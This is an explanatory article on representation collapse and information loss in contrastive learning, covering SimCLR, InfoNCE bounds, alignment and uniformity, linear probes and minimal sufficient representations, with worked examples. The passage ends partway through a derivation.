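# Representation collapse in contrastive learning and the loss of label-relevant information

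## How does contrastive learning work, and what counts as losing information?

Contrastive learning trains a neural network, called an encoder, on unlabelled data. The encoder turns an image, a speech clip or a sentence into a vector, which is a list of numbers that later programs can use in place of the raw data. Training creates two versions of each item, called views, and adjusts the encoder so that views of the same item get similar vectors and views of different items get different ones. Researchers use labels only afterwards, to train a simple classifier on the vectors, for example to tell dog breeds apart.

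In *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) used contrastive learning to train an encoder on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into classes, without showing it the classes. They then froze the encoder and trained a linear classifier on its output. The classifier named the right class 76.5% of the time, matching a standard network trained on the labels from the start, although the contrastive encoder was four times as wide. Researchers now often use their system, SimCLR, to study what contrastive encoders learn and what they miss.

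Contrastive learning can discard features that a later task needs. If the two views of a flower differ in colour, the encoder does better in training by ignoring colour, which is a problem for a botanist who later wants to sort the flowers by colour. Less obviously, the encoder may also ignore a feature that both views share, because it can match the pair without it. Whether either case counts as "losing information" depends on what information means, and researchers use the word in two senses that can give very different answers.

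### The training procedure

SimCLR, for example, takes a batch of images and applies random changes, called augmentations, to each image twice. Each time, it crops a random patch and enlarges it, distorts the colours and blurs the result. The two resulting views, v1 and v2, form a positive pair. The main network, or backbone, turns each view into a backbone representation h of 2,048 numbers. A small second network, the projection head, turns h into a vector z of 128 numbers, and the training loss applies only to z. After training, Chen and colleagues discard the head and keep h, which works better than z on later tasks.

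The encoder also needs negatives, which are examples to distinguish from the positive pair. SimCLR uses the views of the other images in the batch. A batch of 8,192 images yields 16,384 views, so each positive pair has 16,382 negatives.

The two views in a positive pair can be altered copies of one picture, but they can also be a photograph and its caption, or two parts of a recording. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (van den Oord, Li and Vinyals, 2018), which gave the standard loss the name InfoNCE, paired the past of a speech recording with the next 120 milliseconds.

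Similarity here means cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors after scaling each to length one. It runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones. The scaling puts every z on the surface of a sphere. Wang and Isola (2020) point out in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere* that a network free to choose the length of its vectors could make its answers look arbitrarily confident just by lengthening them. Chen and colleagues tried training without the scaling. In the better of two such runs, the encoder picked the true partner 92.1% of the time, but a linear classifier on its representation reached only 57.0% on ImageNet. With scaling and a well-chosen temperature, the encoder did worse at the matching task (87.8%) but much better on ImageNet (64.4%). Doing better at the training task therefore doesn't guarantee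 a more useful representation, a problem that recurs throughout the study of contrastive learning.

InfoNCE treats matching as a multiple-choice question. Given z1, the network has to pick its partner z2 out of a list of N candidates, of which the other N − 1 are negatives. The loss for one pair is

loss = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / ( exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(sₖ/τ) ) ]

where s⁺ is the similarity of z1 to its true partner, the sₖ are its similarities to the negatives, and τ is the temperature, a number that the engineer sets. The fraction in brackets is the probability that the network assigns to the right answer, so the loss is the ordinary cross-entropy of a classifier.

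Suppose an anchor has a similarity of 0.9 to its positive and similarities of 0.1 and −0.2 to two negatives. At τ = 0.5, the three exponentials are e^1.8 ≈ 6.05, e^0.2 ≈ 1.22 and e^−0.4 ≈ 0.67. The positive has a probability of 6.05/7.94 ≈ 0.76, and the loss is about 0.27. If τ is lowered to 0.1 and the vectors stay the same, the exponents become 9, 1 and −2, the positive's probability rises above 0.999, and the loss falls to about 0.0004.

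Temperature also affects how much each negative matters. The push away from a negative is proportional to its share of the sum. In the example, the nearer negative's share is 1.8 times the farther one's at τ = 0.5 and 20 times at τ = 0.1, so a low temperature concentrates training on the nearest negatives. Chen and colleagues got the best ImageNet accuracy at a middle value, with 64.4% at τ = 0.1, compared with 59.7% at 0.05 and 58.0% at 1.

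### Mutual information and the log N ceiling

The theory of contrastive learning leans on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For the two views it is

I(v1;v2) = E[ log ( p(v1,v2) / (p(v1) p(v2)) ) ]

with the average taken over true pairs. It is zero when the views are independent. Base-2 logarithms give the answer in bits and natural logarithms give it in nats, at about 1.44 bits to the nat. The quantities involved differ enormously in size: van den Oord and colleagues remark that an image may hold thousands of bits, while a label with 1,024 possible values holds at most 10. An encoder can keep nearly everything in a picture and still miss the ten bits somebody wants.

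Mutual information enters through a ratio. Let r be p(v2|v1)/p(v2), which measures how much likelier a candidate is once v1 is known than it would be at random. Van den Oord and colleagues showed that the best possible score for a candidate is proportional to r. A rough calculation then leads to their bound. For randomly drawn negatives r averages exactly one, so N − 1 of them add about N − 1 to the denominator, and the loss on a pair is roughly log((r + N − 1)/r). As long as r is small beside N, this is close to log N − log r. The average of log r over true pairs is the mutual information itself, by definition. Hence

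I(v1;v2) ≥ log N − loss.

The same calculation explains why the right-hand side never exceeds log N, however much information the views share. Once r is large compared with N, the loss is already near zero and cannot fall below it. In the three-candidate example, log N is 1.10 nats. If 0.27 were the average loss over many pairs, the views would share at least 0.83 nats, and the near-zero loss at the lower temperature would raise that figure to its maximum of 1.10. A batch of 128 gives a ceiling of 4.85 nats, or 7 bits, and SimCLR's largest batch gives about 14 bits. *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021) notes that the information shared between views of natural images probably exceeds log N, which makes the bound loose.

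*Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues, 2025) proves that for any finite list, the InfoNCE estimate is below the true mutual information, even when the true value doesn't exceed the ceiling. If the true value is 2 bits, a list of four candidates has a ceiling of 2 bits but gives an estimate of at most 1.19, and a list of 64 gives at most 1.93. The paper also corrects the loss so that it estimates mutual information accurately, but this did not improve the representations. A low loss is therefore hard to interpret as a measure of how much information an encoder has kept, let alone whether it kept the right information.

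### Two pressures: alignment and uniformity

A more useful way to look at InfoNCE is to split the logarithm of the fraction into two parts. One part is −s⁺/τ, which falls as the positive pair moves together. The other is the logarithm of the sum over all candidates, which falls as everything moves apart. Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, write the loss for a finite batch in exactly this form. Wang and Isola worked out the limit: as the number of negatives M grows, the loss minus log M approaches

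−(1/τ) E[z1·z2] + E[ log E[ exp(z·z⁻/τ) ] ]

where z⁻ is the output for a randomly drawn other item. The first term is smallest exactly when the two views of every item get identical vectors. Wang and Isola call this property alignment. The second is smallest when the vectors cover the sphere evenly, if the encoder can achieve that, and they call this uniformity.

An encoder can achieve perfect alignment by giving every input the same vector, a useless solution called complete collapse. Every similarity then equals 1, so the positive can't be distinguished from the other candidates and the loss is log N for N candidates. In the three-candidate example, this is 1.10, compared with 0.27 for the working encoder. In the limiting formula, the two terms become −1/τ and +1/τ and cancel to zero. The uniformity term penalizes complete collapse because spreading the vectors out lowers that term below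 1/τ.

Wang and Isola checked that alignment and uniformity both matter by training 306 encoders on STL-10, a small image dataset, with different mixtures of losses. The encoders that did well on the later classification task scored well on both properties. Complete collapse occurred when alignment was weighted far above uniformity, but accuracy hardly depended on the exact weights when the ratio of alignment to uniformity was below about four. When they trained one mediocre encoder further, its accuracy rose if they improved both properties together and fell if they improved only one.

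Neither pressure uses labels, though. Uniformity rewards an encoder for spreading items apart, whichever differences it uses to do so. Two photographs of dogs can end up far apart on the sphere because the dogs differ or because only one of them is standing on grass.

### Four different failures

Four failures recur in the literature, and their names are easy to confuse. An example from *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (Xue, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) helps to tell them apart. It consists of photographs of dogs and cats, some fluffy and some not, some on grass and some in a forest.

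In complete collapse, the encoder gives every input the same vector, whether it shows a dog or a cat, grass or forest, so no classifier using these vectors can do better than guessing.

In dimensional collapse, the vectors differ from one another but fill only a small part of the space available to them. In *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning*, Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021) found that SimCLR's 128-number output z did not vary along some directions. The negatives used in SimCLR's training therefore evidently prevent complete collapse but not dimensional collapse.

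In class collapse, the encoder gives every item in a training class the same vector, so a fluffy dog and a smooth-coated one become indistinguishable. *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Lee, Oh and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in supervised contrastive learning, a variant that uses labels to choose positive pairs and so pulls all the dogs together.

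In feature suppression, the encoder fails to learn one feature shared by both views because another shared feature is enough to solve the training task. For example, if the background, such as grass or forest, is enough to match the views, the encoder may never learn to represent the animal.

These are different failures, and a test for one can miss another. A class-collapsed encoder for ten classes maps every input to one of ten well-separated points, so it identifies the training class perfectly but loses all differences within each class. Those points span at most nine dimensions, so the encoder also looks dimensionally collapsed. A dimensionally collapsed encoder need not be class-collapsed, though, because vectors confined to a few dimensions can still keep every item separate. *Perfectly Balanced* (2022) links class collapse to neural collapse, an effect of training ordinary supervised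 classifiers past the point of zero training error, and treats dimensional collapse separately. Feature suppression can happen without any collapse, so checking only the spread of the vectors can miss it. In *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) proved, for idealised data, that an encoder can suppress a feature and still reach the lowest possible InfoNCE loss.

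### Shannon information and usable information

Suppose Y is the label of some later task. In Shannon's information theory, processing never adds information, so I(h;Y) is at most I(v1;Y), the label-relevant information in the view. The two are equal whenever the encoder maps distinct inputs to distinct vectors, because one could in principle recover v1 from h.

That condition is very easy to meet. A network with continuous outputs hardly ever gives two different photographs exactly the same vector. On any finite set of photographs, even a network with random weights will usually preserve all the label information in Shannon's sense, because a lookup table from vectors to labels would make no mistakes. By this standard almost no encoder loses anything, so the standard doesn't help the botanist much.

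Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019) tested this in *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*. Their two views were the top and bottom halves of handwritten digit images, and they built the encoders out of invertible layers, so the mutual information between the outputs was the same whatever the weights. A linear classifier on the raw pixels of the top half reaches about 85% accuracy. During contrastive training, the accuracy of a linear classifier on the encoder's output rose above that. They then trained another encoder of the same invertible design to make linear classification as hard as possible, and accuracy fell below the pixel baseline, although Shannon information stayed constant in both cases. They make the same point with a thought experiment about a PNG file, which contains everything in the picture, although nobody would expect a linear classifier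 to do well on its compressed bits.

What changed in those runs was how much a particular kind of reader could get out. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, made this precise. Choose a family V of allowed predictors, for instance all linear classifiers. Let H_V(Y|h) be the lowest average log-loss that any member of V can reach when predicting Y from h, and H_V(Y) the lowest it can reach without seeing h. The usable information is the difference:

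I_V(h→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|h)

With ten equally common labels, H_V(Y) is log 10, or 2.30 nats. If the best linear classifier has an average loss of 0.50 nats, the representation holds 1.80 nats of linearly usable information about the label. When V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference with intercepted messages in cipher, which contain the enemy's plans in Shannon's sense but are useless to a reader without the computing power to break the code. Decrypting the messages creates usable information, although no processing can create Shannon information. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a learned representation can likewise have high total information but low usable information if it encodes Y in a highly nonlinear form.

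A linear classifier can extract little information about an object's class from raw pixels, and more from the output of a reasonably trained encoder. Measured by what the classifier can extract, encoding therefore usually increases the information about the class. When experimenters report that contrastive training lost information, they nearly always mean that the representation provides less information about the label Y than another encoder's representation does, or less than the same architecture could have provided.

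The formal definitions of the four failures also differ in whether they describe a loss of Shannon information or of usable information. Robinson and colleagues count a feature as suppressed when the encoder's outputs have the same distribution whatever value the feature takes. This is a Shannon loss, because no decoder, however powerful, could recover the feature. Xue and colleagues say class collapse has occurred when no linear classifier on the outputs can predict the subclass better than chance, which is a loss of usable information. Most experiments report a drop in accuracy, which is milder than either.

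### Probes: three tests of what a representation holds

The standard test is the linear probe, a linear classifier trained on a frozen representation. A nonlinear probe uses a small neural network instead. In fine-tuning, experimenters unfreeze the encoder and continue training all of it on the labelled task. Each successive test can learn more of the task itself, so it relies less on what the encoder has already learned.

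Van den Oord and colleagues show how much the choice of probe can matter. They trained a contrastive encoder on English speech, then trained a linear probe on its representations to identify which of 41 speech sounds was being spoken. The probe was right 64.6% of the time, compared with 74.6% for a network of the same architecture trained directly on the labels. A probe with a single hidden layer reached 72.5%, so much of the information the linear probe missed was still in the representations, in a form that a linear classifier could not use.

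A failed linear probe is weak evidence that something is absent. *Excess Separability* (2026), which reviews the literature on probing, notes that such a failure shows only that the property is not linearly decodable at that point in the network. The failure of a nonlinear probe is better evidence. When Chen and colleagues trained small nonlinear networks to predict which of four angles SimCLR had rotated an image by, the ones given the head output z scored 25.6%, against 25% for guessing.

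A probe's success can also be misleading, because a strong probe can learn the task by itself. If a representation preserves the input, a sufficiently expressive probe can compute from it anything that can be computed from the input. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) proposes training the same probe on a control task with randomly assigned labels, which only the probe itself can learn, and trusting the probe only if it does well on the real labels and badly on the random ones. The paper calls this selectivity. On part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy. This is a fair argument for keeping probes simple. It also makes van den Oord's jump from 64.6% to 72.5% a little ambiguous, since van den Oord's paper reports no hidden-layer probe on an untrained network for comparison.

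Fine-tuning instead measures how good a starting point the encoder is, and it can restore information that pretraining left out. The figures below, from Chen and colleagues, are accuracies in percent on three image datasets. The supervised encoder learned from ImageNet labels, and the last column is for a network that started from random weights and trained only on the dataset being tested.

| Collection | Linear probe, SimCLR | Linear probe, supervised | Fine-tuned SimCLR | Fine-tuned supervised | Trained from scratch |
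|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 60.0 | 68.8 | 92.1 | 91.4 | 91.3 |
| Food | 76.9 | 75.2 | 89.4 | 88.7 | 88.3 |
| Caltech-101 | 93.9 | 94.1 | 94.1 | 94.2 | 72.5 |

On Cars, SimCLR trails by almost nine points under a linear probe, and fine-tuning closes the gap. But a network trained from scratch on Cars does nearly as well as the fine-tuned SimCLR, so the fine-tuned score is little evidence of what SimCLR's representation contained. On Caltech-101, training from scratch reaches only 72.5%, so the pretrained encoder clearly helped. Fine-tuning is a sharper test when labels are scarce. With 1% of ImageNet's labels, a fine-tuned SimCLR reached 75.5% top-five accuracy, against 48.4% for a supervised baseline.

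### Why a probe needs a floor and a ceiling

Accuracy is hard to interpret without a baseline, and chance is too low a baseline because an untrained network's random layers already scatter the input in ways that a classifier can exploit. In the speech experiment, the untrained network scored 27.6% on the 41 sounds. The contrastive encoder beat it by 37 points, compared with a lead of about 62 points over chance. For part-of-speech tagging, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* found that random representations matched one layer of ELMo, a trained language model, in accuracy and differed only in selectivity.

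The accuracy of an untrained network can also vary with the data. Chen, Luo and Li placed handwritten digits of various sizes on a blank canvas and probed an untrained network for the digit's identity. With ten digits, guessing gives about 10%. The untrained network gave 16.5% for the smallest digits and 29.0% for the largest, purely because larger digits have a greater effect on random features. A trained encoder that scored 20% on the smallest digits would have learned very little about them, since its accuracy would be twice chance but only 3.5 percentage points above the untrained network's.

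The supervised network provides an upper reference point for the contrastive encoder's score. In the same experiment, it classified the small digits with 99% accuracy, which shows that the images contain the information and that the architecture can extract it. Without that result, a low score for the contrastive encoder might mean only that the digits were too small to read. The untrained network is also needed, as a lower reference point, to show how much of the score is possible without training.

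A supervised network sets the ceiling only if it was trained on the labels in question. Van den Oord's network was, and so was the one that read the digits. The supervised encoder in the linear-probe column of the table above was trained on ImageNet's classes instead, which encouraged it to discard whatever those classes did not require. SimCLR beats it by 1.7 points on Food and loses to it by 8.8 on Cars, but both encoders have discarded something, so neither score measures how much label-relevant information the images contained.

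## Does the objective keep only what the two views share?

Probes can show that an encoder has lost information about a label, but they do not explain the loss. *Rethinking Minimal Sufficient Representation in Contrastive Learning* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2022) argues that contrastive training leaves an encoder with roughly the information that the two views share and little else, so a label that depends on anything else in the input becomes harder to predict. The claim that the encoder keeps everything the views share has much stronger support than the claim that it drops everything they don't.

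### Sufficient and minimal representations

Wang and colleagues treat v2 as a stand-in for a label. A supervised network learns to extract from an image whatever predicts its label, and a contrastive encoder learns to extract from v1 whatever predicts v2. Two definitions follow. A representation z1 of v1 is sufficient if it reveals as much about v2 as v1 itself does:

I(z1;v2) = I(v1;v2)

A sufficient representation is minimal sufficient, written z_min, if no other sufficient representation holds less information about v1. Wang and colleagues also make the common assumption that, once v2 is known, z_min holds no further information about v1, which is written I(z_min;v1|v2) = 0.

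Processing cannot add information, so I(z1;z2) cannot exceed I(v1;v2). InfoNCE training raises a lower bound on I(z1;z2), so an encoder with enough capacity and data should approach that maximum, where both outputs are sufficient. *A Statistical Theory of Contrastive Learning via Approximate Sufficient Statistics* (Lin and Mei, 2025) proves a version of this result for SimCLR. It bounds the shortfall I(v1;v2) − I(z1;v2) by the sum of two errors. One shrinks as one over the square root of the number of training pairs, almost regardless of batch size. The other does not shrink with more data and reflects how poorly the chosen family of networks can approximate the ideal scoring function for pairs. The theorem assumes that the ratio of a pair's probability as a true pair to its probability as a random pair stays between two fixed positive bounds.

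Wang and colleagues' only argument that the representations are approximately minimal is the clause "since all supervision information comes from the other view". Their theorems describe what follows if this holds.

### What a minimal sufficient representation loses

Take a label Y that a classifier has to predict from v1. Wang and colleagues' Theorem 1 contains the identity

I(v1;Y) = I(z_min;Y) + I(v1;Y|v2)

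The left-hand side is the label-relevant information in the view. I(z_min;Y) is the part that the minimal sufficient representation keeps. I(v1;Y|v2) is the information v1 provides about the label beyond what v2 provides. The views do not share this information, and z_min loses all of it. A sufficient representation that is not minimal can keep some of it, and by the theorem, such a representation has I(z1;Y|v2) more label-relevant information than z_min.

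The proof splits the information v1 contains about the label into a part that v2 also contains and a part that it doesn't. Since z_min is sufficient, it keeps all of the shared part. It keeps none of the other part, because any label information in z_min that is missing from v2 would also be information about v1 that is missing from v2, which minimality rules out.

The identity is exact only under conditions that real data can violate. The assumption about z_min requires the shared information to be a feature that both views contain exactly. Suppose instead that v1 is a fair coin toss and v2 is a report of it that is wrong 10% of the time. The views share 0.53 bits, but no encoder can reduce v1 to those 0.53 bits without losing information about v2, so the smallest sufficient representation is the whole toss. If the label is the toss itself, z_min loses nothing, but the identity gives a loss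 of 0.47 bits.

The proof also requires that v2 add nothing about the label once v1 is known. Suppose v1 and v2 are independent coin tosses and Y records whether they match. v1 alone carries no information about Y, so a representation of v1 has none to lose, yet I(v1;Y|v2) is one bit. Random crops can violate the same condition more mildly, when one crop shows a dog's head and the other cuts it off. When the conditions fail, I(v1;Y|v2) is still the most that any sufficient representation can lose, but the actual loss may be smaller.

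### A worked example

Suppose view 1 shows a circle, an oval, a square or a triangle in red or blue, with all eight combinations equally likely. View 2 shows the same shape, with its colour chosen again at random. View 1 contains 3 bits, and the views share the 2 bits that give the shape. Both conditions hold for any label computed from view 1, and z_min is the shape.

| Label | Bits in view 1 | Bits lost | Bits left in z_min | Lowest possible error from z_min |
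|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape (4 classes) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Colour (2 classes) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Shape and colour (8 classes) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1/2 |

The same encoder is perfect for predicting one label but useless for another. On the eight-class label it is right half the time, compared with one in eight for guessing, so a benchmark score could look respectable even if the representation contained no information about colour.

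z_min is minimal only for predicting v2, so it can also hold more than a label needs. If the label is only whether the shape is round or angular, it takes up one bit, and z_min still holds two bits. Tsai, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Self-supervised Learning from a Multi-view Perspective*, prove that the surplus is I(v1;v2|Y), the shared information that is unrelated to the label. Training without labels gives no information about which shared features a later task will need.

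### The error theorem compares bounds

The last column of the table gives the Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve with a given representation. Wang and colleagues bound it with an older inequality between uncertainty and error:

Bayes error ≤ 1 − exp(−H(Y|z))

H(Y|z) is the uncertainty about the label, in nats, that remains once z is known. In the eight-class problem z_min leaves one bit, or 0.693 nats, so the bound on the error is 1 − e^−0.693 = 1/2. This equals the true error, because a classifier given the shape has to guess between two equally likely colours.

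A sufficient representation with some unshared label information leaves less uncertainty about the label than z_min does, so the upper bound on its error is lower. Wang and colleagues conclude that z_min should have the higher error rate. But the theorem compares only the upper bounds, and the errors may be equal. Suppose 10% of items have a certain label. A classifier with no information guesses that no item has it, and is wrong 10% of the time. If the classifier is given the colour, and 20% of red items and no blue items have the label, "no" is still the best guess for both colours. The error stays at 10%, although the bound drops from 28% to 22%.

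At least for deterministic encoders, a minimal sufficient representation can't have a lower Bayes error than another sufficient representation, because a classifier can always compute the minimal one from the other and ignore the extra information. The theorem doesn't establish whether that extra information lowers the error. The result is stronger for continuous labels. If the prediction errors follow a uniform, Laplace or Gaussian distribution, the smallest achievable squared error is proportional to exp(2H(Y|z)), so any extra label information reduces it.

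All of this is about Shannon information. Wang and colleagues assume that a representation holds its information in the form that best suits the classifier, so their theorems don't cover information that is present but hard to extract.

### Maximising mutual information removes nothing

The theorems describe z_min, so they apply to contrastive encoders only if training produces something close to it. Whether it does depends on the score function, which turns two outputs into the number that InfoNCE compares across candidates. SimCLR uses cosine similarity divided by the temperature, but the score could be any function of the two outputs.

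The ideal score depends only on r, which is how many times more likely a candidate is given v1 than at random. In the example, r is 4 for any candidate with the right shape, whatever its colour, and 0 for every other candidate.

An encoder that copies its input exactly, colour included, gets the same loss as one that outputs only the shape, because a free score function can recover the shape from each copy, ignore the colour and give the ideal score every time. With two candidates to choose from, the negative has the same shape as the positive a quarter of the time. The two candidates then get equal scores, and the loss is log 2, or 0.69 nats. Otherwise the loss is practically zero, so the average is 0.17 nats for both encoders. Losing part of the shape raises the loss. An encoder that outputs only whether the shape is round or angular gets 0.35 nats, and one that outputs only the colour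 gets 0.69, the same as guessing.

In general, with an unrestricted score function and unlimited negatives, the best loss obtainable from z1 exceeds the best obtainable from v1 by I(v1;v2) − I(z1;v2). This follows from Lin and Mei's equivalence between different definitions of sufficiency. The gap is zero for every sufficient representation, whether it is minimal or an exact copy of v1. So training with supervision only from the other view neither rewards nor penalises the encoder for keeping the colour.

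Other theorists have reached the same conclusion and designed losses around it. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Multimodal Representations through an Information Bottleneck*, argue that InfoNCE tends to produce sufficient representations that need not be minimal, because the loss imposes no condition on information specific to one view. They add a penalty on the squared distance between the outputs for the two views. Tsai and colleagues had earlier used a contrastive loss to extract the shared information and the same kind of penalty to discard the rest. The penalty would be unnecessary if maximising mutual information both extracted the shared information and discarded the rest.

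### What training does in practice

Experiments also show that InfoNCE training does not simply maximise mutual information. Tschannen and colleagues trained invertible encoders on halves of handwritten digits, so the mutual information between the outputs could not change. The InfoNCE estimate still rose, because training made the outputs easier to match with the bilinear score function, a dot product with adjustable weights.

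In another run, Tschannen and colleagues used encoders that could discard information. They initialised the encoders close to the identity function, which keeps everything, and added the same faint random noise to both halves of each digit. The noise was therefore shared information, and an encoder that maximised mutual information would have preserved it. During training the encoders became steadily harder to invert, judging by the ratio between their strongest and weakest amplification of changes in the input. Tschannen and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the encoders heavily attenuated part of the noise. InfoNCE training can evidently push out even information that both views contain, although a weakened signal still counts as information in Shannon's sense.

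The choice of score function also affected the results. Tschannen and colleagues compared the bilinear score with two more flexible ones built from small neural networks. The most flexible was a network that took both outputs together as its input. A linear classifier trained on the resulting representations did barely better than one trained on raw pixels, while the bilinear score led to clearly better representations. With another estimator of mutual information, the bilinear score gave the lowest estimate of the three and the best classification accuracy. This is probably because a flexible score function can do much of the matching by itself, which leaves less for the encoder to learn. They also trained convolutional and fully connected encoders to reach the same estimate of mutual information. The convolutional encoders gave clearly better classification, so the estimate did not determine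 the quality of the representation.

### Exact alignment does remove it

SimCLR's score function is far from free, because cosine similarity is highest when the two outputs are identical. This is what can force the colour out, and the argument takes two lines:

1. If f(v1) = f(v2) for every positive pair, then z1 = f(v2), so v2 determines z1.
2. Once v2 is known, nothing about z1 remains uncertain, so I(z1;v1|v2) = 0.

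In the example, a red square and a blue square can form a positive pair, so they must get the same output, which therefore can't contain the colour. The argument also works for two different encoders, such as one for photographs and one for captions, if their outputs are always the same.

In the example, cosine similarity does push the encoder towards discarding colour. In Wang and Isola's limit of many negatives, with τ = 0.5, an encoder that ignores colour and places the four shapes at equal angles has a loss of −1.20 (the limit subtracts the logarithm of the number of negatives, so it can be negative). An encoder that places all eight combinations of shape and colour at equal angles has a loss of −0.40. With a free score function, both could reach −1.39, which is minus the two shared bits expressed in nats, so keeping colour would not raise the loss.

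In this example, an encoder that ignores colour can reach the lowest possible loss at any temperature, given enough dimensions. Replacing the red and blue vectors of each shape with their average never raises the loss, because the uniformity term is convex and the alignment term depends only on the averages. Restoring each average to length one, by adding a component in a direction that no other vector uses, does not raise the loss either.

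The claim that contrastive training keeps only what the views share therefore has two sources. The InfoNCE loss leads the encoder to keep the shared information with almost any reasonable score function. A score function that is highest when the two views' outputs coincide leads the encoder to drop the rest, but the encoder is certain to do so only when the outputs coincide exactly.

The theorem requires exact alignment, which real training approaches but doesn't reach. Suppose the encoder maps the red and blue versions of each shape to vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.98, and shifts every red shape in the same direction. The loss rises by only 0.005 nats, yet a linear classifier can still read the colour without error, so the representation keeps the full bit of colour information. Experiments are therefore needed to tell whether a trained encoder discards unshared information or only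 encodes it at a smaller scale.

### Evidence from simulations and from SimCLR

In *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021) prove a general version of the alignment argument. They assume that a smooth, invertible process generates each input from two sets of hidden variables: content, which augmentation never changes, and style, any part of which it may change. They consider an encoder that minimises the distance between its outputs for the two views while making the distribution of outputs as spread out as possible. If the output has exactly as many dimensions as there are content variables, it contains all the content and none of the style. An output that depended on style would differ between the views of some items, and an output that omitted some content would be less spread out than it could be.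 They note that InfoNCE approximates this objective as the number of negatives grows.

They tested the theorem on synthetic data with five content and five style variables, using InfoNCE with a distance-based similarity. They then tried to predict the hidden variables from the learned representation. The scores below are R², the share of the variation the prediction explains.

| How the data arise | Content | Style |
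|---|---|---|
| Every style variable changes, all variables independent | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Each style variable changes with 75% probability, all independent | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| As above, with dependence within content and within style | 0.98 | 0.37 |
| As above, and style also depends on content | 0.99 | 0.80 |

Content survived almost perfectly in every setting, as the theorem predicts, and style largely vanished when the variables were independent. The 0.80 in the last row does not necessarily contradict the theorem, since style that depends on content can be predicted from content alone. The 0.37 is harder to explain this way because content carries no information about style in that setting, so some style must have survived in the representation. Evidently, a network trained on finite data only approximates the theorem's result, even in a simulation built to satisfy most of its assumptions.

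Wang and colleagues infer that SimCLR's representation was already close to minimal, because adding penalties designed to remove unshared information, including the one from Tsai and colleagues, hardly changed accuracy. After training on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a linear classifier reached 85.8% without a penalty and 85.9% or 86.2% with one. On a flower dataset that the encoder had not trained on, it reached 42.8% without a penalty and 43.2% or 43.9% with one.

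That inference is weak. For unit vectors, the squared distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine similarity, so the penalty repeats a term already in InfoNCE, and increasing its weight may have little effect whether or not the representation is minimal. Wang and colleagues also chose the strength of each penalty that gave the best accuracy on the training dataset, which favours settings that don't lower accuracy.

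Their experiment on training time is more persuasive. When they trained SimCLR on CIFAR-10 for 100 to 600 epochs, or passes through the data, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose while average accuracy on other datasets fell, as expected if longer training removed features that the views did not share and that only the other tasks needed. The benefit of their training method, which makes the representation retain more of its input, fits the same explanation. But these experiments measured only accuracy. Wang and colleagues did not estimate mutual information directly because such estimates are often inaccurate in high dimensions, so a loss of usable information, rather than of information itself, would explain the results just as well.

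### The argument reaches z and not h

The alignment argument applies to the vector that the similarity measure compares, which in SimCLR is the projection head's output z. Two views can have quite different backbone representations h and still get the same z if the head removes the difference. Tschannen and colleagues point out that the boundary between encoder and score function is blurry for this reason. When researchers train with a plain dot product but take features from an earlier layer, the layers above it become part of the score function.

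For h, the score function is the projection head followed by cosine similarity, which is much more flexible than cosine similarity alone. The head can ignore the colour in h, just as a free score function ignored the colour in an exact copy of the input. To minimise the loss, h must still contain the shared information, since z can't contain anything that h lacks, but h doesn't have to discard the rest. Wang and colleagues trained their linear classifiers on the frozen backbone, so their accuracy figures are for h, whereas the strongest argument for minimality applies only to z.

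## Under what conditions is the label information guaranteed to survive?

A minimal sufficient representation loses I(v1;Y|v2), the information that v1 provides about the label beyond what v2 provides. If v2 alone predicts the label as well as both views together, the loss is zero. Guarantees based on this and related observations all assume something about how the views relate to the label, which nobody can check without labels. Some ensure only that the representation keeps its mutual information with the label, while others ensure that a linear classifier can extract it.

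### When either view is enough

Tsai and colleagues assume that I(v1;Y|v2) is at most a small number ε. They prove that every sufficient representation, minimal or not, then keeps at least I(v1;Y) − ε of the label-relevant information. They consider the assumption mild for images, because augmentations change an image's style and labels usually depend on its content. They note that the assumption fails if an augmentation adds so much noise that it hides the object.

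In one of their experiments the assumption holds by construction. The first view is a handwritten character, and the second is a shifted or rotated drawing of the same character, often by a different person. The views share only the character's identity, which is also the label. But picking such pairs requires knowing the label, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary augmentations satisfy the assumption.

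Tsai and colleagues also bound the Bayes error of a sufficient representation:

Bayes error ≤ 1 − exp(−(log 2 + P·log K + ε))

Here K is the number of classes and P is the Bayes error of a representation learned from the labels. If P and ε are both zero, no uncertainty about the label remains, so the true error is zero. The bound is still 50%, which is useless for a two-class label. The gap comes from the log 2 term, which a loose step in the proof introduces.

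Tosh, Krishnamurthy and Hsu (2020), in *Contrastive learning, multi-view redundancy, and linear models*, prove something more useful in practice, namely that a linear predictor can succeed. They treat the label as a number, so the best prediction from v1 is the average label given v1, written E[Y|v1]. Two quantities measure how much worse each view does alone than both do together:

ε₁ = E[(E[Y|v1] − E[Y|v1,v2])²]

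ε₂ = E[(E[Y|v2] − E[Y|v1,v2])²]

They then consider a roundabout way of predicting the label from v1: work out which second views are likely, and average the predictions that those second views would give. Call the result μ(v1). Its mean squared distance from the best prediction that uses both views is at most

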